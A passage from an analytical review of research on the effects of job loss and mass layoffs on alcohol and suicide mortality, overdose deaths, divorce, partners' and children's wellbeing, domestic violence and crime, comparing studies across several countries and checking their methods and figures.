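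Selection can bias results even when the workplace has closed. *Unemployment from stable, downsized and closed workplaces and alcohol-related mortality* compares Finns who became unemployed with a control group. Eleven to twenty years later, the hazard of dying from an alcohol-related disease was 2.46 times as high as in the control group among people who had left stable workplaces, and 2.13 times as high among people from closed ones. If employers' choices about whom to dismiss explained the link, the figure for closures should be close to 1. But everyone in these groups had become unemployed, and heavy drinkers may be less likely to find another job after a closure. The Danish study avoids this problem by counting everyone at the closing plant, including those who went straight into new work.

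Surveys that ask people how much they drink come closest to showing whether job loss starts a drinking habit, but they don't isolate job losses caused by workplace closures. De Goeij, Bruggink and colleagues (2017), in *Harmful drinking after job loss*, linked Dutch health surveys from 2004 to 2013 to tax records. Before the 2008 crisis, people who had lost a job were no more likely than others to drink harmfully. During the crisis, those who had been out of work for more than six months had 1.4 times the odds of drinking at least six glasses in one day every week. Heavy drinkers being more likely to lose their jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because that should weaken the link when many people are losing their jobs.

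*Job Loss, Unemployment and the Incidence of Hazardous Drinking* covers Europeans aged 50 to 64 and reports that those who lost jobs drank more. Overall, 6.6% of people in the study became hazardous drinkers between 2006 and 2012. The study could not establish whether the job loss or the drinking came first, and Airagnes and colleagues showed in France that heavy drinking also predicts leaving work.

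Money may also affect whether unemployed people drink more. In *Smoking, drinking and body weight after re-employment*, people who had been unemployed without benefits had 1.76 times the odds of increasing their drinking compared with people who had worked throughout, while those with benefits had 1.05 times the odds. But only 126 of the 3,330 respondents had been unemployed, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap widely.

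### Suicide and unemployment insurance in the United States

Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, tested whether benefits protect against suicide. They combined death records for Americans aged 25 to 54 with counts of mass layoffs in 3,071 counties for every quarter from 1995 to 2010. A layoff counted if at least 50 people from one private employer claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks, which is a lower bar than the 30 percent rule. Their equation is, in simplified form:

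suicide rate = δ₁B + δ₂L + δ₃(B × L) + controls

B is the state's maximum weekly benefit in hundreds of dollars. L equals 1 if the county had a mass layoff in the previous quarter and 0 otherwise. The controls remove lasting differences between counties and anything that affected a whole state in a given year or the whole country in a given quarter.

Hill and colleagues estimate 0.23 extra suicides per 100,000 people, a 6 percent rise on the average of 3.8 suicides per quarter. They calculate that another $100 a week in benefits would reduce that increase by 0.06, or more than a quarter.

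However, δ₂ is the effect of a layoff when B is zero. Every state pays something, so B is always above zero, and the effect in a given county is 0.23 − 0.06B.

| Maximum weekly benefit | Extra suicides per 100,000 people in the next quarter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (Alabama, 2010) | 0.11 | +3% |
| $354 (sample average) | 0.02 | about +0.5% |
| $721 (Massachusetts, 2010) | −0.20 | −5% |

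Where benefits were average, a mass layoff hardly changed the county's suicide rate. The predicted fall in suicides in Massachusetts is implausible and probably comes from assuming that each extra $100 of benefits has the same effect. The remaining finding is that suicides rose after layoffs in states with low benefits.

The timing supports a causal reading. Suicides rose in the quarter after the layoffs and then returned to normal, with no rise before the layoffs or in the quarter when they happened. The effect was concentrated among men and among people aged 45 to 54, with nothing detectable at 18 to 24 or 56 to 64. However, cancer deaths also rose after layoffs, and higher benefits offset that rise too. This is a reason for caution, because cancer can hardly respond to a layoff within three months. Hill and colleagues say the cancer result may be chance, since they tested several causes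 of death, but some other difference between counties could also explain it.

They also overestimate the effect of higher benefits. They calculate that an extra $100 a week would prevent about one suicide a year in the average county, enough to justify the cost. But they assume 425,825 residents aged 25 to 54 per county, which would put well over a billion people in the United States. Their summary statistics give about 42,570, and with that figure the extra $100 would prevent roughly one suicide per county every ten years.

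### Overdose deaths

The same study found no clear effect of layoffs on drug overdose deaths in the following quarter. The best-known evidence that job losses do raise these deaths comes from car plants. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) studied 112 counties that depended heavily on manufacturing and were within commuting distance of a car assembly plant. A nearby plant closed between 2002 and 2009 in 29 of these counties, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open until at least 2016.

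Before the closures, the two groups of counties had almost the same rate of opioid deaths, about 1 per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65. The rate then rose faster in the closure counties every year for five years. By the fifth year, they had 8.6 more deaths per 100,000 than expected from the comparison with the other counties (confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6). The paper reports this as an 85 percent increase over the 12 deaths per 100,000 in the other counties, but 8.6 is 72 percent of 12, so the absolute number is safer to use.

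The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among white men aged 35 to 65. Many of the younger men had probably never held a long-term job at the plant. The death records did not include occupations, so the study cannot show whether the dead were displaced workers, their children or neighbours who would once have expected to work there.

The study also can't fully separate the effect of lost jobs from that of drug supply. The comparison accounts for national changes in supply, but heroin may have reached the closure counties earlier or in larger amounts. A local surge in supply should also have reached nearby counties with less manufacturing, yet those counties showed a much smaller, statistically insignificant increase after the closures. But the closures took place in only ten commuting zones, so a coincidental rise in supply in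 a few of them could still have affected the result.

The car plant study and the quarterly study do not really conflict, because a rise that builds over five years would hardly show up in the first three months. The quarterly result is harder to reconcile with *Unemployment Insurance and Opioid Overdose* (Wu and Evangelist, 2022), which also combined data on county layoffs and state benefits. It too found almost no link between layoffs and opioid deaths at average benefit levels. But in states with benefits well below average, each additional percentage point of the workforce laid off was associated with 0.64 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people, a rise of 6.5 percent.

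The studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. Wu and Evangelist compared each year's deaths with layoffs over that year and the one before, which allows time for an addiction to develop. Hill and colleagues looked for deaths in a single quarter.

Hill and colleagues also used stricter controls. They compared counties within the same state and year, whereas Wu and Evangelist adjusted for state economic conditions such as income and poverty. Without these controls, Hill and colleagues found the same pattern as Wu and Evangelist, in which overdoses rose after layoffs, but less where benefits were higher. The effect shrank by about two thirds when they adjusted for the make-up of each county's population, and most of the rest disappeared when they compared counties within the same state and year. Wu and Evangelist's estimate of the protection from benefits fell by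 40 percent when they allowed each state its own trend, so some of their result probably reflects states with low benefits where overdoses were rising for other reasons. But Hill and colleagues acknowledge that such strict controls can hide slow effects, so their result does not rule out a rise that takes a year or two.

Quarterly data probably isn't the whole explanation. Columbia University researchers used quarterly county data from 2014 to 2020 and reported that unemployment benefits can help protect against overdose deaths. By then heroin and fentanyl had replaced prescription pills as the main causes of these deaths, so the effect of losing an income may have changed.

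### Deaths of despair

Much of the interest in overdoses and job loss comes from the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the phrase "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease. These deaths rose sharply among middle-aged white Americans without a college degree. In *Deaths of despair redux* (2018), Case and Deaton write that they "were choosing a label, not an explanation". Their tentative explanation is a long deterioration in the lives of less-educated Americans who reached adulthood after 1970. Wages fell and good jobs became scarcer, but marriage, churchgoing and union membership also changed.

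Christopher Ruhm, another economist, replied that the growing availability and falling cost of opioids explain far more of the rise than economic decline does. He found that overdose deaths rose more in counties where economic conditions worsened, but that other differences between the counties accounted for nearly all of this relationship.

Case and Deaton answered that they had already rejected the theory Ruhm was testing. In their own data, deaths of despair kept rising through the 2008 recession, regardless of what happened to incomes. Both sides therefore agree that the ups and downs of the economy between 1999 and 2015 explain little. They disagree about whether a slower decline made people vulnerable before the drugs arrived. Case and Deaton accept that opioids "added fuel" to the crisis, but they point out that suicide among white Americans aged 25 to 64 rose in every state between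 1999 and 2015, and that deaths from alcoholic liver disease and cirrhosis rose in all but two. They also argue that Ruhm counted suicides by drugs as overdoses and left out the largest category of liver deaths, which made the drug problem look bigger relative to suicides and alcohol deaths.

Studies of sudden local job losses lie somewhere between these positions. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, a survey of research on the overdose epidemic, rates several of them as relatively strong evidence that losing work opportunities raises overdose deaths. Ruhm's argument still has force, because despair would have killed fewer people without a supply of lethal drugs. The car plant study fits an explanation that combines despair and drug supply, and its researchers say their findings do not diminish the role of supply.

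Studies that follow individual workers can support only part of Case and Deaton's account. They show that losing a job raises the risk of suicide for a few years and makes alcohol problems worse, even among men with steady work histories in a country with a strong welfare state. They provide much less evidence about drugs. The Danish study did not report overdoses separately, but it found only 8 extra deaths per 10,000 men from all external causes over four years. Five of those were suicides, so few could have been overdoses. These studies also cannot detect despair in people who never had a good job to lose. Case and Deaton's definition of deaths of despair excludes heart disease, the largest source of extra deaths after the Danish closures.

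Displaced workers' own suicides and alcohol deaths are probably a small part of the American crisis of suicide, alcohol and drug deaths. In Denmark, suicide and alcohol caused about 10 extra deaths per 10,000 displaced men over four years. If that rate applied to all 7.4 million Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.5 million a year, each year's job losses would eventually cause around 2,500 extra deaths. Opioid overdoses alone killed 46,802 Americans in 2018. The American effect could easily be two or three times the Danish one, but even then it would be small by comparison. This rough calculation leaves out overdoses and deaths among families and neighbours.

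## What does job loss do to marriages, partners and children?

Counts of deaths among displaced workers don't include harm to the people they live with. In some countries, researchers have looked for this harm using registers that link workers to their spouses. The evidence is clearest for divorce and the health of displaced men's partners, and more divided for children.

### Layoffs, closures and divorce

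Charles and Stephens (2004), in *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce*, studied American couples who were surveyed repeatedly from 1968 to 1993. A couple's yearly chance of divorce rose for about three years after the husband was laid off, but did not rise if he lost his job because his plant closed.

The results imply that about 2.3 percent of the couples divorced in an average year. At that rate, a husband's layoff roughly doubled the risk, to nearly 5 percent a year, or about 24 extra divorces per 1,000 couples in each of the three years. A wife's layoff raised the risk by less at first, and that increase could be due to chance, but her risk of divorce was also higher more than five years later.

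Charles and Stephens explain the difference by what the other spouse can learn from a job loss. Everyone loses their job when a plant closes, so a wife learns nothing about her husband from it. In a layoff the employer chooses whom to let go, so she may conclude that his employer noticed unreliability or a bad temper that she would also have to live with, and that he is a worse partner than she had thought.

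Charles and Stephens support this explanation by comparing job loss with disability. Five years after losing a job, husbands earned 7 percent less than before, while husbands who had become disabled earned 24 percent less. Yet disability had no detectable effect on divorce. Wives' job losses cost families little money but still seemed to raise the risk of divorce about as much as husbands' did. If couples divorced mainly because of lost income, one would expect disability to raise the risk more than job loss does, and husbands' job losses to raise it more than wives'. But Charles and Stephens acknowledge that people may also stay with a disabled spouse because leaving would look shameful.

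Selection could produce the same results even if spouses learned nothing from the layoff. A man who is easily bored might neglect both his job and his marriage, and so be more likely to lose both. Charles and Stephens reply that such a man should have a higher risk of divorce every year, whereas the risk rose only soon after the layoff. This answers the objection for fixed traits, but not for a crisis that begins at a particular time. A man who starts drinking heavily may lose his job and his marriage within a year or two of each other, with neither loss causing the other.

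Couples in which the husband had been laid off more than five years earlier were less likely to divorce than other couples. The difference came entirely from layoffs early in the marriage. Perhaps those layoffs quickly ended the weakest marriages and left the stronger ones. Charles and Stephens say they can't explain why divorce did not also become less likely in the years after wives' layoffs.

### Closures in Sweden and Norway

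Workplace closures lead to divorce in Scandinavia. If a closure gives spouses no new information about their partners, it should do so only through lost income. *Lost jobs, broken marriages* (Eliason 2004) compared married Swedes whose workplaces closed in 1987 with couples unaffected by closures. By 1999, 14.5 percent of the couples in which the husband had lost his job had divorced, compared with 12.6 percent of the others. The gap was larger when the wife had lost her job, at 17.1 percent against 12.9 percent.

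These raw figures do not adjust for differences between the couples. The final version of the study did, and found that a husband's job loss raised the risk of divorce by 13 percent over twelve years. The estimate for wives was almost the same, but could be due to chance. Much of the raw gap for wives therefore seems to come from differences between the couples.

The risk of divorce in Sweden rose immediately after the closures, eased, and then rose again in the early 1990s, when the country had its worst recession since the 1930s and many of the workers displaced in 1987 lost their jobs again. The timing suggests that repeated job losses damage a marriage more than a single one, though Eliason did not test this directly.

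The Norwegian evidence is stronger because the sample is much larger. *Plant Closure and Marital Dissolution* (Rege, Telle and Votruba, 2007) studied about 81,000 couples who had married by 1992. It compared husbands whose 1995 workplace closed or shrank by more than 90 percent by 2000 with husbands whose workplace did not shrink. By 2003, closure had raised the chance of divorce by 0.78 percentage points, or 11 percent, from a base of about 7 percent. This intent-to-treat estimate includes husbands who did not lose their jobs, so it probably understates the effect on those who did.

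Closures between 1996 and 2000 did not predict divorces in 1995–96, as they would have if the men at failing plants had already been more prone to divorce.

| Husband's job loss | Increase in divorce | Extra divorces per 1,000 couples | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US layoffs | about 100% | about 70 | first 3 years |
| US plant closures | none detected | – | – |
| Swedish closures (raw figures) | 15% | 19 | 1987–99 |
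| Norwegian closures | 11% | 8 | 1995–2003 |

The American closure result is compatible with the Scandinavian ones. Its best estimate was a fall in divorce, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 70 percent to a rise of nearly 50 percent, which includes an 11 percent rise. Rege and colleagues add that selection would produce this pattern of a large effect after layoffs and none after closures. The Scandinavian figures are therefore a better guide to what job loss itself does to a marriage, and the American layoff figure probably mixes this effect with the existing problems of the workers employers choose to lay off.

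Lost income does not seem to explain the Norwegian divorces. Plant closures cut husbands' 2003 earnings by about 5 percent, but adjusting for earnings hardly changed the estimated effect on divorce. The effect was larger, at 1.1 points, in couples where the husband had earned at least a quarter more than his wife. Closures of wives' plants had no significant effect. Rege and colleagues think the husband's failure to fill the role of breadwinner strains the marriage. But a 5 percent loss is small, so we can learn little from the Norwegian data about couples who lose a third of their income.

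One of their checks complicates the breadwinner explanation. In some closures, at least 90 percent of the departing workers went straight to the same new employer, and few of the men can have spent any time out of work. Divorce still rose about as much after these reorganisations as after ordinary closures, so upheaval at work may be enough to strain a marriage.

The American data are also old. *When It Rains It Pours* notes that most research on job loss and divorce uses data from the 1970s and 1980s, when marriage was changing fast. Its analysis of American couples from 2000 to 2012 again found that the effect of displacement depended on which spouse lost the job.

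### The partners of displaced men

A workplace closure can harm a man's partner even if the couple stay together. *In sickness and in health*, the Finnish study of couples, covers workers aged 20 to 49 whose private-sector workplaces closed between 1991 and 1993, during the country's deep recession. It compares them over 20 years with other workers who had partners.

| Extra deaths per 10,000 displaced men | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
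|---|---|---|
| The men themselves | 14 (+20%) | 69 (+12%) |
| Their partners | 10 (+28%) | 41 (+14%) |
| Both | 24 | 110 |

Women's job losses had no such effect on either partner. The study found no difference in death rates before the closures among the workers or their partners. The effect on partners was weaker after mass layoffs than after closures, so the figure of 41 may be too high for job losses in general.

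The working paper reports 1,451 years of life lost per 1,000 displaced men, but its own figures give that number per 10,000. Among 10,000 displaced men there were 69 extra deaths, and at about 21 years lost per death, that comes to about 1,450 years. This is under two months per displaced man, much less than the Pennsylvania estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 years, partly because it counts only deaths within 20 years of displacement.

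The researchers tested several explanations for the partners' deaths and for the difference between men and women.

**Extra work by the partner.** Women took on little extra work after their partners lost their jobs. Their employment fell slightly in the first two years and later rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and their earnings rose by about 3 percent. These changes were too small for extra work to have worn many women out or done much to protect their families.

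**Lost income.** Displaced men lost 17 percent of their earnings over five years, and public benefits replaced about a third of that. Before the closures, a man who earned 10 percent less was about 2.7 percent more likely to die within five years. At that rate, a 17 percent loss would raise deaths by about 4.6 percent, less than a quarter of the actual 20 percent rise. Even this estimate is probably too high, because poor health also lowers earnings. The men's lost earnings explain only 10 to 12 percent of the extra deaths among their partners.

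Women's earnings also fell 31 percent in the worst year, compared with 33 percent for men, without any rise in deaths. But women had earned less to begin with, so their families lost less money.

Grief doesn't appear to fully explain the partners' extra deaths. People often die sooner after losing a spouse, and displaced men were dying at higher rates. But bereavement affected men and women about equally, and the extra deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for the displaced worker's death.

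More couples separated in the second year after a man lost his job, but the rate then returned to normal. The pattern was similar after women lost their jobs, so separation can't explain the difference between the sexes.

**Roles in the family.** Men's mortality rose whether or not they had been the main earner. Their partners' mortality rose more in more traditional couples, such as those in which the man earned most of the income or the woman had no job. Partners with dependent children at home had no extra mortality, and the researchers suggest that children help women cope. Few women of this age die in any given period, so the smaller groups contain few deaths, and the evidence for this result is much weaker than for the overall one.

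None of these explanations accounts for most of the partners' deaths, and no single cause of death rose clearly enough among partners to help explain them. The researchers conclude that a man's job loss does much of its harm through stress and lost standing. They infer this mainly from the failure of the other explanations and from the men's hospital records, which show that displaced men were 17 percent more likely to need hospital treatment for mental illness over five years.

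### Violence at home

Death and divorce records miss harm inside couples who stay together. *Job Displacement, Unemployment Benefits and Domestic Violence* (Bhalotra, Britto and colleagues, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) linked Brazilian employment records to court cases and compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. A man's job loss raised his chance of facing a domestic violence case by about a third, and a woman's job loss raised her chance of being the victim in one by more than half.

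Women's job losses therefore matter here, unlike in the Finnish deaths. A woman who loses her income may find it harder to leave an abusive partner, and couples can spend more time together at home after either spouse loses a job. But court records include only reported cases, and losing a job could change whether a victim goes to the police.

Workers who qualified for unemployment benefits were no less likely to be involved in domestic violence while the payments lasted than workers who narrowly missed out, and they were more likely to be involved after the payments stopped. The researchers' explanation is that benefits ease the loss of income but also keep people out of work longer, which increases the time victims spend with violent partners. Higher benefits did seem to offer some protection against suicide in the United States. Cash payments alone might therefore prevent some of the harm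 to displaced workers without making their partners any safer.

### Children

Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2012) found in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* that Finnish couples had fewer children after the woman lost her job, mainly when she was highly educated.

Researchers disagree more about the effects on children who are already born. The best-known evidence of lasting harm is a Canadian study, *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008), which followed almost 60,000 father-child pairs. It compared fathers who had earned similar amounts until some of them lost their jobs in firm closures in 1982. As adults, the displaced men's children earned about 9 percent less than the other men's children, and were more likely to claim unemployment insurance or social assistance. Children from the poorest families accounted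 for most of the effect.

In *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, Hilger (2016) found much less harm in the United States. He used tax records covering 7 million fathers' layoffs to compare children whose fathers lost their jobs before the children reached college age with children whose fathers lost them afterwards, too late to affect the decision to enrol. All of these fathers lost a job at some point, so he was not comparing them with men who had steadier careers. The layoffs cut family income sharply but reduced college enrolment by less than one percentage point and had only a small effect on early earnings.

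Hilger also tried the firm-closure method on his own data and found larger effects. He attributes this to selection, because children whose fathers worked at failing firms would have done somewhat worse anyway. This weakens the Canadian result but does not overturn it, because the Canadian study matched fathers on years of earlier earnings, and an average effect over 7 million layoffs can be small even when poor families are seriously harmed.

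Effects on school results are easier to detect but modest. Stevens and Schaller (2011) found that a parent's job loss raised an American child's chance of repeating a school year by 0.8 percentage points, or about 15 percent. In Sweden, Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd (2020) found no harm to children's health, schooling or early careers after workplace closures, although the parents' work and relationships suffered. They suggest that generous benefits, two-earner families, free education and public health care protected the children.

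Another Norwegian study found that the closure of a father's plant lowered his children's marks at the end of compulsory school, but only where the local job market was weak. His lost income, divorce and moving house did not explain the fall. The closure of a mother's plant slightly improved her children's marks, perhaps because she had more time for them.

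## Do laid-off workers commit more crime?

Studies of workers in Norway, Denmark, Brazil, Colombia and Washington State have found that they commit more crime after losing a job in a mass layoff. A newer study of nine American states found no such rise. It also raises doubts about part of the earlier evidence, since a worker can lose his job because of an arrest, and in payroll records this can look like a layoff that led to a crime.

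### The studies that find a rise

Rege and colleagues followed 361,385 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40 who worked full-time and had been at the same plant for at least two years. Of these, 83,974 left during a mass layoff. The researchers measured criminal charges, which Norwegian police register after investigating a crime and concluding that a particular person committed it. The baseline rate was 1.96 percent a year. Displacement raised it by 0.38 percentage points in the year of the job loss, the 20 percent rise mentioned earlier. Property crime charges rose 60 percent, and charges for violence, drink and drugs, and serious traffic offences also rose. The effect then weakened, and after four years it was no longer statistically significant.

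Bennett and Ouazad (2020), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, studied long-serving Danish workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 1994. The 2016 working paper covers 102,376 men born between 1945 and 1960 who had worked full-time for one firm for at least three years, and it counts offences that led to a conviction. Before the layoffs, 1.33 percent of the men who would lose their jobs committed such an offence each year. The rate rose by 0.52 percentage points in the year of the job loss and was still 0.46 points higher four years later. Most of the increase was property crime, mainly theft, and violent crime did not measurably change. In a separate summary, Bennett and Ouazad add that men with a university education committed no more crime after losing their jobs, and that the effect was about three times as large among single men.

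The 0.38-point rise in property crime is 58 percent of the average rate for all men of that age, which was 0.65 percent. Bennett and Ouazad describe the rise as about 26 percent of the average, but that percentage is for crime overall.

In Brazil, Britto and colleagues matched about 1.2 million men aged 20 to 50 who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2012 and 2014 with similar men at firms that had none. Over the next four years, losing a job raised a man's yearly chance of being prosecuted for a crime by 23 percent, or 0.12 percentage points from a base of 0.52 percent. Prosecutions for crimes with an economic motive, such as theft and drug dealing, rose by 43 percent. Prosecutions for violent crime, including homicide, rose by 17 percent, and those for homicide alone by 32 percent. The 0.12 and 0.52 figures are too low because many court records do not name the defendant. Adjusting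 for the missing names would roughly double both but leave the percentage increases unchanged.

*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) linked the records of 457,096 formal workers in Medellín to every arrest in the city from 2006 to 2015. It compared workers at firms that cut between 30 and 90 percent of their staff in 2010 with workers at other firms. It counted only each person's first arrest, because a prison sentence affects the chance of later arrests. Arrests rose in the year of the layoffs and stayed higher afterwards. Relative to the fall in employment, the increase was larger than in Norway, Denmark or Washington State.

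*The Effects of Job Loss on Crime* (Rose, 2018) examines workers in Washington State who already had criminal records and were 38 years old on average. It compares about 2,800 who lost their jobs when a large group left the same firm with about 3,400 co-workers who stayed. Among those who lost their jobs, the chance of committing an offence that led to a new charge rose by 2.2 percentage points in the quarter of the layoff and by 1.8 points in the next. Within three years, about 25 percent of those who stayed had offended again, and the figure was roughly 7 points higher among those laid off. Property crime and domestic violence roughly doubled around the time of the layoff.

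| Place and period | Outcome | Baseline rate | Relative rise | Extra people per 10,000 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, year of job loss | Criminal charge | 1.96% a year | 20% | 38 |
| Denmark, year of job loss | Offence leading to conviction | 1.33% a year | 39% | 52 |
| Brazil, average of next four years | Prosecution | 0.52% a year | 23% | 12 a year |
| Washington State, people with records, quarter of job loss | Offence leading to a charge | about 5.5% a quarter | about 40% | 220 |

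Even if these estimates are right, very few displaced workers without a record turn to crime. Rege and her co-authors calculated that if a tenth of Norwegian men under 40 lost their jobs each year, about 800 more people would face charges each year. That is about 1 percent of the 84,000 people charged in Norway in 2010.

### How an arrest can look like a layoff

Duan Zhang's *The effect of job loss on crime* tests the usual method on American data. It links quarterly wage records to criminal justice records in nine states from 1995 to 2020.

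She first counted workers as displaced if they left a firm in the quarter of a mass layoff, as most researchers do. Convictions for felonies, the more serious crimes in American law, rose by 40 percent in that quarter. When she corrected for cases in which the crime caused the job loss, the increase was close to zero.

Most wage records don't include the date a job ended or the reason. The timeline below follows two invented workers at a firm that dismisses 40 of its 100 employees on June 15.

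| Date | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | At work | At work |
| April 20 | At work | Police arrest him for theft |
| April 27 | At work | The firm dismisses him over the arrest |
| June 15 | Loses his job in the layoff | Already gone |
| June 24 | Police arrest him for theft | – |
| What the quarterly records show | Last pay, theft and mass layoff, all in April–June | Last pay, theft and mass layoff, all in April–June |

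The layoff may have led to A's crime but cannot have led to B's. The two men have identical records, so the usual method treats both as displaced workers who turned to crime.

A few workers who lose their jobs because of an arrest are enough to distort the result, just as a few deaths can distort estimates of mortality after layoffs. Suppose 10,000 people work at shrinking firms, 4,000 of them are laid off, and 2 in every 1,000 commit a felony in any given quarter whether or not they lose their jobs. The 4,000 will include 8 offenders, and the other 6,000 will include 12. If 3 of those 12 lose their jobs because of an arrest, the records will show 11 offenders among 4,003 displaced workers. The apparent crime rate is then 2.7 per 1,000, a rise of 37 percent, although the layoffs caused no crime.

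The choice of comparison group can also inflate the estimated effect of job loss on crime. Researchers often require comparison workers to keep their jobs for the rest of the year, which excludes anyone fired over an arrest and makes the group look more law-abiding. When Rege and her co-authors dropped this requirement, their estimate for the year of the job loss fell somewhat but remained statistically significant.

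Zhang used an intent-to-treat estimate so that a worker's arrest could not affect whether he counted as displaced. She compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, whether or not they lost their jobs, with workers in the same state and industry who had similar work histories and criminal records but whose firms had no mass layoff. About 70 percent of the workers at the shrinking firms did lose their jobs, and Zhang scaled up her estimates to account for those who did not. She found no significant effect on crime, and her estimates rule out a rise of more than 7 percent in the probability of a conviction.

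### Which earlier results survive

Zhang's objection is strongest against studies whose data don't show whether the crime or the job loss came first. The Danish study largely avoids it because its records give the day of each offence and the week unemployment benefits started. Bennett and Ouazad counted only offences committed after the week of the job loss, so they would not have counted Worker B's theft.

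A different weakness of the Danish study is that employers may have had reasons for choosing the men who lost their jobs. At firms with a mass layoff in 1990, 4.72 percent of the long-serving men lost their jobs that year, compared with 3.93 percent the year before, so most of these job losses might have happened even without the layoff. The men who lost their jobs had crime rates in 1985–89 no higher than those of similar men who kept theirs, so the reasons probably did not include a criminal record. But some of the men could have begun to drink or run into debt shortly before they lost their jobs.

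The Norwegian estimates are more vulnerable to reverse causality because they group events by year. Charges for violence rose more in the year before the job loss than in the year of the loss. Rege and her co-authors think that men may have been reacting to the coming layoff, but they cannot rule out reverse causality. When they removed every man charged in the year before the job loss, the estimate for the year of the loss fell by 18 percent, and the estimates for the next two years fell by 8 and 4 percent. Reverse causality could therefore explain some of the initial rise, but probably not most of the rise that followed.

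In Washington State, Zhang's objection applies mainly to the quarter of the layoff. Rose checked whether employers had fired groups of workers for committing crimes together, and found that more than 30 percent of the workers had offended in only 1.3 percent of the layoffs. That check would miss a single worker like B, who loses his job over an arrest in the same quarter as a layoff. The 1.8-point rise in the following quarter is more reliable because those offences came after the job had ended. The effect over three years was also nearly as large when Rose left out the quarter of the layoff. But a man who loses his job over an arrest may offend again, so some of the later crimes could still have nothing to do with the layoff.

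### The Brazilian checks

Brazilian court records usually show when a prosecution began, which can be long after the crime. But when police catch someone in the act, a judge must decide at once whether to detain him, so the record begins close to the date of the crime. Britto and his co-authors therefore repeated their analysis month by month using only these arrests. They found no rise in the months before the job loss and a rise of 134 percent afterwards. This suggests that employers were not often dismissing men because of an arrest, since arrests would then have risen shortly before the dismissals.

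These arrests also help answer the objection that police and prosecutors may pay more attention to unemployed men, because officers have less discretion when they catch someone committing a crime. The 134 percent figure still should not replace the main estimate of 23 percent, because arrests in the act are a small share of all prosecutions and are more common for robbery and drug dealing, which rose the most after job loss.

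Unlike most wage records, the Brazilian data record whether an employer dismissed a worker for misconduct, and the study excluded those dismissals. But the sample could still include workers who were dismissed because they had been arrested. Under Brazilian law a pending prosecution is not grounds for dismissal for cause, so an employer who wanted to get rid of an arrested worker would have to dismiss him without cause.

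Larger layoffs provide a better test, because an arrest has less effect on who loses a job when nearly everyone does. The *Supplement to “The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil”* (Britto et al., 2022) reports how the results change as the layoffs get larger.

| Share of the firm's workers dismissed | Gap in prosecutions before the layoff | Rise in prosecutions after the layoff |
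|---|---|---|
| At least 33% | 31% | 23% |
| At least 50% | 27% | 19% |
| At least 75% | 16% | 17% |
| At least 90% | 4% | 20% |
| Plant closure | 14% | 16% |

Before the ordinary mass layoffs, the displaced men were already 31 percent more likely to be prosecuted than the comparison group. This earlier gap almost disappeared in layoffs where at least 90 percent of the workers lost their jobs, presumably because employers could no longer choose whom to keep. If employers' choices explained the rise in crime after the layoffs, that rise should have disappeared too, but it stayed between 16 and 23 percent.

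Britto and his co-authors also made an intent-to-treat estimate, the closest match to Zhang's method. They compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs to everyone at similar firms without them. Prosecutions rose by only 3 percent and earnings fell by 9 percent. Intent-to-treat estimates understate the effect on dismissed workers, and this one is reduced further because some workers at the other firms also lost their jobs.

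To compare this with the main result, they divided the change in crime by the change in earnings. Crime rose by 0.41 percent for every 1 percent of earnings lost, compared with 0.58 percent in the main analysis. They call the two figures very similar, but the intent-to-treat figure is about 30 percent lower. Displaced men lost 40 percent of their earnings on average, so the lower figure implies that crime rose by about 16 percent instead of 23 percent. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that crime rises in proportion to lost earnings. The margin of error is also wide, roughly 2 to 30 percent, so the Brazilian check supports a real effect but does not rule out one as small as Zhang's upper limit.

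Two other results also avoid the problem by counting everyone at the firm. The earlier Norwegian study of closing plants found a 14 percent rise in charges among young unmarried men. In Medellín, Khanna and his co-authors counted workers as displaced if their firm had a mass layoff, so an arrest could not move anyone into that group. Most arrests in the city also take place at or near the scene of the crime.

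The evidence that job loss raises crime is strongest in Brazil and Medellín, and reasonably good for young unmarried men in Norway. The initial jumps in crime in the Norwegian and Washington studies are the least reliable results. The true increase is probably closer to 15 percent than to the 40 percent that the usual method can produce.

### Why the American result might differ

Zhang's result may be right for the United States even if job loss raises crime elsewhere. Part of the difference could come from how researchers measure crime. Zhang counted convictions, while the Norwegian and Brazilian studies mainly counted charges and prosecutions, which include weaker cases. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Danish study counted only offences that led to a conviction, and Britto and his co-authors got the same result in Brazil when they used convictions instead.

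Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Rege and her co-authors expected job loss to raise crime more in the United States than in Norway, where unemployment benefits typically replace about two-thirds of earlier earnings. Zhang found the opposite. Harsher punishment might explain this by deterring some Americans. The Norwegian study reported imprisonment rates of about 751 per 100,000 people in the United States and 91 in Norway. In Brazil, job loss had about as large an effect on crime in places with low murder rates as in places with high ones, so the country's high level of violence does not seem to explain its result.

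The studies also cover different groups of workers. The Norwegian study covers only men aged 40 or under, and the main Brazilian and Danish estimates are also for men. Zhang's sample was workers at shrinking firms in general, so crime could have risen among the people most likely to offend without showing up in her average.

The effect of layoffs on crime may be concentrated among people with criminal records, but the two American studies are still hard to reconcile. Suppose people with records account for half of convictions among laid-off workers. If layoffs raised their offending by 30 percent, as Rose found, total convictions would rise by 15 percent even if no one else was affected, which is twice Zhang's upper limit. The share could be much lower than half, because people with records rarely hold steady jobs. In Rose's data, fewer than a third of them had any formal work in a typical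 quarter.

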